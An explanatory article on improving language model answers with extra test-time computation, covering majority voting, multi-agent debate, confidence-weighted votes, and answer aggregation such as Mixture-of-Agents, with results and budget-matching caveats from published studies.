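# Multi-agent debate, answer aggregation and execution feedback for improving language model outputs

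## What counts as improving a model's answer, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its answer to a question is one of many continuations it could have produced. Researchers can get better answers by training a better model or by using more computation on each question with the same model. They call this extra computation test-time compute. A system can run the same model several times and combine the answers, or have several models critique one another's answers. If the answer is a computer program, the system can run it and report any failures to the model. The benefits of test-time compute are easy to overstate, because many methods that use ten times as much computation, including some very simple ones, will beat a single answer.

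### Why one model gives many answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt gives much the same answer every time. Usually it samples instead, picking a token at random according to the probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values near zero approach greedy decoding and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical for methods that need varied answers.

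One different token early in a response can change everything after it. This matters more now that models reason in writing. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so two samples may set up the same word problem differently and reach different numbers. Newer reasoning models are trained to do this, often at great length, in "thinking" tokens that the user may never see.

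There are four basic ways to use these varied answers. The simplest, called self-consistency, is to sample several answers independently from one model and take the most common one. The second is multi-agent debate, in which several agents, each a running instance of a model with its own prompt and context, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The third is to merge the answers using a model called an aggregator, which reads several candidates and writes or selects a final one. The fourth is to run the output and return any compiler error or failed test to the model so it can revise.

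*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over sampled chains of thought. In 2023 Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, Madaan and colleagues proposed self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, and Chen and colleagues proposed self-debugging, in which a model uses the results of running its code to revise it. Mixture-of-Agents, in which models propose answers and models in later layers synthesise them, followed in 2024. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), the papers that introduced debate and Mixture-of-Agents evaluated them against single-model baselines. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency on grade-school maths problems, using the same number of generations for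 each, and found that debate did no better.

### Producing a correct answer and recognising it

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and only the fourth works. Whether that counts as success depends on whether there is a way to pick out the fourth. One standard measure, pass@1, is the share of problems solved by a single submitted program. Another, pass@k, also called coverage, is the share for which at least one of k programs is correct, even if there is no way to tell which one.

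If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of being right, coverage after $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. Real models fall well short of that. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose average solve rate on MATH benchmark problems is 27%. At that rate, the formula gives 96% coverage after ten attempts. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and more attempts at those rarely help.

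Recognising the right answer is the job of a verifier, meaning anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates: unit tests, a majority vote, a second model acting as judge, or a reward model trained to score answers. Verifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes set a ceiling. Say a verifier accepts correct candidates with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. As Iyengar shows, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises with the number of samples only as far as

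$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$ and a model that is right 30% of the time, that comes to 79%. On a task where the model is right 10% of the time, the same verifier does no better than 50%, however many samples the system draws.

Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers a user would receive. On MATH, coverage reaches 98% for a Llama model, while majority voting over the same samples stays near 43%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported that voting saturates while pass@k keeps climbing, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that voting and reward models both levelled off by about 100 samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

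Pass@k for one method should not be compared with pass@1 for another unless the task has a checker that is almost always right, such as a formal proof checker. With such a checker, coverage translates almost directly into solved problems.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Self-consistency needs no verifier beyond counting, which makes it the natural yardstick for everything more elaborate. Take a question with two options and a model whose independent answers are right with probability 0.6. A majority of three is right if all three answers are ($0.6^3 = 0.216$) or if exactly two are ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$), which adds up to 64.8%. More votes help further, provided the model started out on the right side of one half:

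| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 9 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 98.0% |

This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. As the top row shows, voting amplifies whatever answer the model already favours, even a wrong one. If a model had a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a test and a 0.4 chance on the other half, it would score 50% both before and after the vote, even though its accuracy on every question would change.

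Voting over several answers can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. The losses on individual questions contradict the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples. The claim can also fail for averages, since *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains on modern models flatten early and in some configurations reverse.

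With more than two possible answers the threshold drops, since the right answer only needs to beat the most popular wrong one. In the model in *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), the right answer leads once single-answer accuracy exceeds $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers that match the most popular wrong one. If all wrong answers are the same, the threshold is one half, as before. If only a quarter of them match, it is 20%. Open-ended arithmetic problems allow many different wrong answers, which helps explain the large early gains. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Their baseline was one greedy chain of thought, so the gain required 40 times as many generated answers.

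All of this assumes independent errors, and models repeat themselves. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters, then $n$ votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of $\rho = 0.3$, where eight attempts shrink to 2.6 effective votes. No number of attempts gets past $1/\rho$, here about 3.3.

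Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) polled Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for trading signals. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been 64.9% accurate, which implies about 60% accuracy for a typical single model. The majority vote was 59.9% accurate. The error correlation was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

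Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which hurts voting. But the average share of questions on which fewer than half of eight samples were right also fell, from 36.9% to 13.6%, which helps voting. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the MATH-500 problems, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score, whether thinking was on or off. A gain in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without the starting accuracy.

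### Why the baseline decides the verdict

A debate among three agents over three rounds makes nine calls to a model. If it does better than a single call, the improvement may come from the exchange of arguments or simply from making nine attempts instead of one, and this comparison can't separate the two. The obvious control is to generate nine independent answers and take a vote.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether debate helps. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyzed the results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer averaged 67.0% and a five-agent debate averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the five agents' initial answers, before they read each other's responses, averaged 74.7%. Compared with that vote, the discussion lowered the score by about three points and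 required extra computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi repeated the exercise across published studies. In the five that reported both kinds of baseline, the multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against a sampled baseline. He estimates that most of those 53 wins over the greedy answer were within statistical noise. Six of the nine studies in his audit were sceptical re-examinations of multi-agent methods, so the proportion does not carry over to the wider literature.

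He offers a useful rule for reading such comparisons. A method gets credit for a gain only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the method did, but a baseline that used no more than the method is enough to deny the gain. A comparison has a matched budget when each method may use the same amount of some stated resource. Debate sometimes wins under a matched budget. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) matched the number of calls, giving self-consistency nine samples because its debates used three agents over three rounds, and its modified form of debate still did better.

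### Which budget?

A comparison can match methods on model calls, generated tokens (what the models write), total tokens (what they write plus what they read), thinking tokens, money, or wall-clock time from question to final answer. Two methods can match on one of these measures and differ widely on another, mostly because debaters have to read each other's answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on several of these measures in one experiment with 23 small open models. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% over four tasks, a vote over nine samples averaged 84.8%, and a single answer averaged 80.4%. Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as voting, so the two methods are about equal if only generated tokens count. When the tokens the models read are included, debate used 3.4 times as many, enough for about 30 independent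 samples. Debate also took 1.6 times as long in wall-clock time. Voting is preferable when speed matters, because independent samples can run in parallel while each round of debate has to wait for the one before.

Reading can also leave agents fewer tokens for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had agents read and reason within one fixed token window, and self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The gap between the two methods was widest when the window was small and nearly disappeared when it was large.

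A different kind of test matches only thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026) ran one in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require chaining several facts. At 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 0.370 accuracy and a single agent 0.290. At 500, debate averaged 0.380 and the single agent 0.390. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because that budget leaves no room for useful reasoning. Much of debate's lead at 100 tokens also comes from two Gemini models, whose budget settings they found poorly controlled how much thinking the models did.

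Giving methods the same token limit does not ensure that they use similar numbers of tokens. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each method 960 generated tokens per question and tested two small models on two datasets. Debate won one of the four model-dataset combinations, a three-way vote won two, and a single greedy answer won one. In the combination that debate won, by 43.7% to 40.3%, the median debate used 518 tokens and the median vote used 26.

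Comparing methods by time gives yet another ordering. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, complained that work on allocating such budgets had largely ignored delay and counted only tokens. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) found that accuracy levels off when plotted against elapsed time, whereas earlier plots against generated tokens showed a steady rise. Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods at equal estimated computing time, which included both arithmetic and moving model weights through memory. On 1,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Llama 3.1 70B, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points (13 questions), and Mixture-of-Agents beat self-consistency by 2.7 points.

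Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched total tokens on 250 questions from the same benchmark and got the opposite order. Debate scored 1.5 points below self-consistency, a difference well within the noise, and Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 points below it. The reversal may come from matching a different resource, but he also used a different model, the 8-billion-parameter member of the same Llama family, and a small model may be worse at using what others have written. We therefore can't tell from these two experiments how much of the difference comes from the choice of resource.

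## How does a debate between language models work?

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of multi-agent debate. The agents are copies of one model, and none has a side to defend, so the procedure is more like comparing notes than an ordinary debate.

### The basic protocol

With $n$ agents and $r$ rounds, it runs as follows:

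1. Send the question to each agent separately. The $n$ answers, with their reasoning, make up round 1.
2. Show each agent the latest responses of the other $n-1$ agents and ask for an updated answer.
3. Repeat step 2 until every agent has answered $r$ times.
4. Take the final answer from each agent's last response and return the most common one.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision in step 2 more or less like this:

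$$g_i^{t} \sim l_i\left(q,\; g_i^{t-1},\; \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j\neq i}\right)$$

Here $g_i^t$ is agent $i$'s response in round $t$, $q$ is the question, and $l_i$ is the model that agent $i$ runs on. Every agent works from the previous round's responses, so the order of the agents within a round makes no difference.

Papers count rounds differently, which matters when comparing how many model calls they use. In the code that Du and colleagues released for maths problems, the independent answers count as the first round, so three agents and two rounds take six calls. Wynn and colleagues number the independent answers as round zero, so two rounds with three agents take nine calls.

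The prompts are short. For a grade-school maths problem, the first prompt contains the problem, a request to explain the reasoning, and a format for the final number. The second contains the other agents' full responses, the problem again, and a request for an answer "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". Each agent's context includes the whole conversation so far, with its own past answers and the responses it has read from other agents.

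In each round after the first, $n$ agents together read $n(n-1)$ new responses, or 6 for three agents and 20 for five. To reduce this reading in larger groups, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT first condense the other agents' responses into one summary, which also improved accuracy on arithmetic. They also found that in long debates the models mostly focused on the most recent responses.

Small changes in the prompt's wording affect how quickly agents change their answers. When the prompt presented the other responses as "additional advice", agents kept their own answers for longer than when the instruction was to update them "based off the opinion of other agents". They took longer to agree, but their final accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems was higher.

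### One agent corrected, another misled

Du and colleagues printed transcripts of several debates, including some that failed. In one that succeeded, two agents had to work out 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. In round 1, the first agent gave −244 without showing any working. The second did the multiplications first, got 4 + 138 + 24 − 288, and answered −122, which is correct. In round 2, the first agent read this working, went through the same steps and changed its answer to −122. The second agent read the first's answer of −244, redid its own calculation and kept its answer.

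In another debate, the agents agreed on a wrong answer. The problem was to find how many people attended a concert if Courtney's figure of 48 overstated the number by 20%. The first agent correctly set up $1.2x = 48$ and answered 40. The second took 20% off 48 and answered 38.4. In round 2, the first agent wrote that the other solution had misread the percentage, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 and gave that as its own answer. The second agent kept its method and rounded the result to 38. After one more round, both agents answered 38.

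The prompts in the arithmetic and concert examples asked for much the same thing. The protocol has no step that checks which agent is right, so the result depends on whether the model can tell good reasoning from bad when it sees both. This was easy in the arithmetic example, because only one answer came with any working. It was harder in the concert example, because both answers came with working and the wrong working looked plausible.

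Debate can also produce a correct answer that none of the agents gave at first, which a vote over the first answers cannot do. When two agents were asked to compute 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, they first answered 269 and 369, but both reached the correct answer of 275 after reading each other's work. If debate corrects answers in this way more often than it replaces right answers with wrong ones, it should be more accurate than a vote.

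### What the first results compared

The original experiments ran three GPT-3.5 agents for two rounds on about 100 questions per test. The figures below are accuracies from the conference version, which Du, Li and colleagues (2024) published under the same title. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions across 57 subjects. In self-reflection, a single agent criticises and revises its own answer.

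| Test | Single answer | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |

On arithmetic, debate scores 14.8 points higher than a single answer and 6.8 points higher than the vote. Its lead over the vote was nearly twice as large in the 2023 preprint, where debate had the same score but the vote scored only 69.0%. On GSM8K, debate answers four more questions in a hundred correctly than the vote does, a difference about the size of the standard error. The vote also seems to have counted one answer per agent, which would mean it used three model calls while debate used six.

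Wynn and colleagues later ran the same kind of debate with three copies of GPT-4o-mini and compared the results with a vote over the agents' first answers. Debate changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three tests, raising it on two and lowering it on one. On GSM8K, the vote already scored 94.0%, which left little room for improvement, and debate scored 94.4%.

### Opposing sides and a judge

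A second design makes the agents disagree. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, argued that once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea. They therefore used two language models as debaters and a third as judge. The affirmative debater gives its answer. The prompt then tells the negative debater that it disagrees with this answer, and asks for its reasons and its own answer. After each exchange, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and the debate stops if it has. If the debate reaches its round limit first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

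In one example, the models had to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a path with four times the small circle's radius. A single chain of thought and self-reflection both gave 3, which is tempting because it is the ratio of the circumferences. In the debate, the negative side argued for 4, and the judge accepted it.

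On 200 puzzles of this sort, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate, while GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. GPT-3.5 with debate did beat a single GPT-4 answer at translating ambiguous Chinese sentences, which is the more widely quoted result. Human raters gave the debate's translations 3.78 out of 5 and GPT-4's 3.41 when a word was ambiguous, but the scores differed by at most 0.04 on the other two kinds of sentence.

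Both tests consist of items where the obvious answer is usually wrong, which favours a method that requires one side to disagree. When the first answer is right, the negative side must still disagree, and the judge has to recognise that the objection is wrong. Liang and colleagues found that only a modest level of antagonism worked well, and that a model acting as judge tended to prefer the debater that ran on the same model.

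Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, call this design "adversarial debate" and the Du protocol "interactive debate". In their definition of adversarial debate, the negative side reads the affirmative side's solution before writing its own, so there are never two independent answers to count.

Debate with a judge can be confused with a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which AI systems argue in front of a human to help the human oversee a system whose claims would be hard to check unaided. The methods described here aim only to produce a better final answer.

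### Different models and a weighted vote

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, kept the cooperative format but used three different models: ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round it reads all the answers, grouped so that explanations for the same answer appear together, along with the confidences. Where the dataset allows, the prompt also includes a few worked examples of human explanations that had previously led the other models to correct a mistake. Discussion ends when all three agree, or after at most three rounds. The team's answer is

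$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ rescales that confidence into a weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent chose answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Two agents with weights of 0.3 each would lose to a single agent with a weight of 0.8.

ReConcile's headline gain was 11.4 points, on questions about dates, where it scored 86.7% and a debate among three copies of Claude 2 scored 75.3%. But a single answer from Claude 2 scored 78.7% on the same questions, so debating had made Claude 2 worse, and ReConcile's lead over its best member was 8.0 points. Chen and colleagues also tested self-consistency with as many calls as ReConcile used on average, but sampled only from ChatGPT. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the self-consistency vote scored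 73.3% and ReConcile scored 79.0%.

Their round-by-round results are more informative about the discussion itself. On StrategyQA, a weighted vote over the three models' first answers was already 74.3% accurate. Accuracy rose to 77.0% after one round of discussion and 79.0% after two, then fell to 78.7% after the third. Discussion therefore improved accuracy here, though each test had only 100 questions.

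Chen and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Using ChatGPT for all three agents lowered the score by 6.8 points, the largest drop, while removing confidence estimates lowered it by only 1.3. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of model diversity, but part of it may have occurred because Claude 2 was better than ChatGPT at these questions on its own.

### Reading only some of the answers

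An agent doesn't have to read the responses of all the others. If six agents all read one another's responses, they read 30 per round, but if they are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' responses, they read 12. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) compared several such arrangements with fully connected debate and found accuracy as good or better with much less computation. Giving the stronger models more connections helped in teams of mixed models.

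Later methods choose the connections more carefully. CortexDebate links agents to the peers it estimates will be useful, and AgentPrune removes redundant links. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) chooses links during the debate based on the agents' confidence, disagreement and past reliability. It is unclear how much of this complexity is necessary. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) argues for a much simpler, cost-efficient alternative in which each agent reads randomly chosen peers with no repeats.

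### Ending by vote or by consensus

A debate also needs a rule for when to stop and what to return. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested seven such rules while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Three agents with automatically generated expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model, discussed questions from six datasets. Under the three consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, they pick one, rank them, divide points among them, or approve as many as they like.

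The table shows average scores for each family of rules, alongside the score for a single chain-of-thought answer. The averages leave out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision. The first three tests mainly require knowledge, and the last three mainly require reasoning. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and uses F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. MuSR consists of murder mysteries.

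| Test | Single, 8B | Vote, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Single, 70B | Vote, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

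With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tests, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on the knowledge tests. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend choosing the decision rule based on the type of task. They suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes them check one another's facts.

The larger model's results support this advice much less. Voting's average lead on reasoning fell to 4.4 points, and consensus's lead on knowledge fell to 0.7. Most of the original reasoning gap came from MuSR, where the small model failed to follow the prompt both alone and under consensus. The large model followed it, and the gap on MuSR disappeared. The remaining gap comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0. In the 8B results on that test, voting did better on questions that the passage answers, but consensus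 did better on those it doesn't. On four of the six tests, the 70B model did better with a single chain of thought than with either kind of debate.

Debates decided by voting took 3.38 rounds on average and those decided by consensus took 1.42, because agents could agree in the first round but could not vote before the third. Consensus therefore needs less computation, but the difference in rounds also means that comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it.

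Agents may also agree too easily early in a debate. In this set-up they speak in turn, and they often only refined the first agent's answer. Under approval voting, they endorsed so many solutions that 59% of the MMLU debates ended undecided. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft its own answer before reading any others, as in the Du protocol, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, which worked only with voting, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. In that version, agents drafted alone and then saw only the solutions from the previous round.

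## How are several answers merged into one?

Self-consistency and most debates end by counting matching answers. This works for numerical answers, but two good essays never match, and two correct programs rarely do. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) left voting out of its programming test for this reason. Voting also loses correct answers that only a minority of samples reach. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used test groups in which at most three of eight candidate solutions were right. Voting scored 22.7% with eight candidates and 22.6% with eighteen.

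A system can instead pick one candidate by a method other than counting, or have an aggregator write a new answer based on all the candidates.

### Picking one candidate

The smallest change to voting is to give some votes more weight. Suppose three models independently answer a question with two options, one with 90% accuracy and the others with 60%. If their votes count equally, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. For independent voters, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong model now always outvotes the other two, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

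In practice nobody knows these accuracies exactly. A system can estimate them from earlier questions, or ask each model how confident it is, as ReConcile does. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested the use of stated confidence outside debate. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 eight times on each of 150 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires long web searches. A single run scored 50.2%, a plain vote 60.7%, and a vote weighted by stated confidence 66.7%. Returning the most confident run's answer scored highest, at 70.7%.

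Stated confidence was much less useful for long medical answers, where it poorly reflected the model's reliability. On HealthBench-Hard, which grades such answers against a list of criteria, the answer with the highest stated confidence scored 8.8, while an average answer scored 9.7.

A model can also judge the candidates. It can score each one separately, but choosing the better of two answers may be easier than scoring either one. PairRanker, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares candidates in pairs. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes seven, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate. *GenSelect* (2025) has a reasoning model compare the candidates and choose one. The model sees summaries because early experiments found no significant benefit from showing it the complete reasoning.

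More recent selection methods try to give the judge better evidence. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) breaks candidate answers into claims and uses a limited budget to check the claims that could change which answer is chosen. *TRACE* (2026) uses information from all of a search agent's runs to decide which run's answer to return. *FUSE* (2026) combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers without needing any questions with known answers.

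### When a merge can succeed and a selection can't

All these methods return an answer that some candidate already gave. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) call this zero-sum in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, because it discards everything useful in the losing candidates. Suppose three agents have to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

- Agent A correctly counts 33 multiples of 3. It stops its list of multiples of 5 at 95, so it counts 19, and it adds the two to get 52.
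- Agent B correctly counts 20 multiples of 5, but rounds 33.3 up to 34 multiples of 3. It answers 54.
- Agent C ends both lists one number too early, at 32 and 19. But it notices that the 6 multiples of 15 are in both lists, subtracts them, and answers 45.

No vote or judge can pick the right answer here, because 52, 54 and 45 are all wrong. An aggregator that takes the correct step from each solution gets the right answer, 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed the method in *CoT-based Synthesizer* around this possibility.

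The aggregator still has to pick the correct steps from the agents' answers. Following the majority at each step would fail here, because two of the three agents counted 19 multiples of 5 and two ignored the overlap. The aggregator has to check the steps itself, and a model that can do this reliably may have been able to solve the problem with little help.

Now suppose A and B both forget the overlap and write tidy solutions giving 33 + 20 = 53, while C correctly answers 47. If the aggregator relies on the agreement between A and B, it will write an equally tidy solution that also gives 53. A good judge would do better here by picking C.

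### Mixture-of-Agents

The best-known method of merging is Mixture-of-Agents, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Their main version used six open models in three layers:

1. Each of the six models answers the question independently. Models in this role are called proposers.
2. Each of the six models receives the question and all six answers from the first layer, and writes a new answer.
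3. A single aggregator receives the question and the six second-layer answers, and writes the final answer.

This takes 13 model calls. If $x_1$ is the question and $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$, the input to the next layer is

$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\left[A_{i,j}(x_i)\right] + x_1,$$

where $\bigoplus$ places the $n$ responses in a synthesis prompt and $+$ joins pieces of text. The prompt warns that some of the responses may be biased or wrong, and tells the model that it "should not simply replicate the given answers". Nobody has to train anything, since the method works entirely through prompts.

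Small details of the aggregator's prompt can affect the merged answer. *Thomson* (2026) shuffles the candidate answers and tells the aggregator to respond as if it were addressing the task directly. Without that instruction, phrases like "combining the best of both responses" appear in the final answer.

Unlike debaters, the models don't keep a record of the whole exchange, so adding layers doesn't make the prompts longer. The drawback is that a good answer from one layer can be lost if the next layer synthesizes the answers poorly. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the method to hardware design code, identifies this as a critical weakness. Wunderlich and colleagues found that Mixture-of-Agents outperformed debate at equal computing time. They mostly got the best value with one more proposer than layers, such as three proposers and two layers.

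Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o scored 57.5% and the best of the six open models scored 51.3%. A cheaper two-layer version scored 59.3% at about the same price per answer as GPT-4o. These results compare merged answers with single answers, and they measure a GPT-4 judge's preferences, not correctness. On MT-Bench, also graded by GPT-4, the open-model system scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

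The aggregator model did much worse on AlpacaEval when it had to pick one of the proposers' answers instead of writing its own, so synthesis involved more than choosing an answer. But the merged answers tended to resemble the better proposals most closely, and in one printed example, about the song "Smooth", the merged answer got the same preference score as the best proposal, 0.99.

A model can be good at proposing answers without being good at aggregating them. WizardLM was the best proposer in the group, but with the same six proposers, it scored 52.9% as an aggregator, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B.

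### Several models, or one model several times?

Wang and colleagues concluded that proposals from different models work better than repeated samples from one model. With two layers, six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six samples from a single model scored 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned this conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, draws all the proposals from the best available model and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. With the same benchmark and aggregator, six samples from WizardLM scored 65.7%, while one answer from each of the six models scored 59.1%.

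The disagreement seems to come from which single model was used. The original paper's 56.7% matches its figure for Qwen1.5-110B as the only proposer, and Qwen was weaker than WizardLM on this test. With WizardLM as the only proposer, Wang and colleagues got 63.8%, which was higher than their mixture's score.

Li and colleagues then used three small models, one general, one for coding and one for maths. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposals on three tests with definite answers: MMLU, the MATH competition problems, and CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best mixture chosen separately for each test.

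| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the test | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures, general model aggregates | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Samples from the best model, general model aggregates | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Samples from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Self-MoA beats every mixture here, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. I think it is more striking that on CRUX and MATH even the best mixture, despite using seven calls, did worse than a single answer from the right specialist (first row). On MATH, Self-MoA also scored below the single answer when the general model did the merging, presumably because that model was worse at maths than the model whose answers it was rewriting. When the maths model did the merging, Self-MoA scored only 0.2 points above the single answer.

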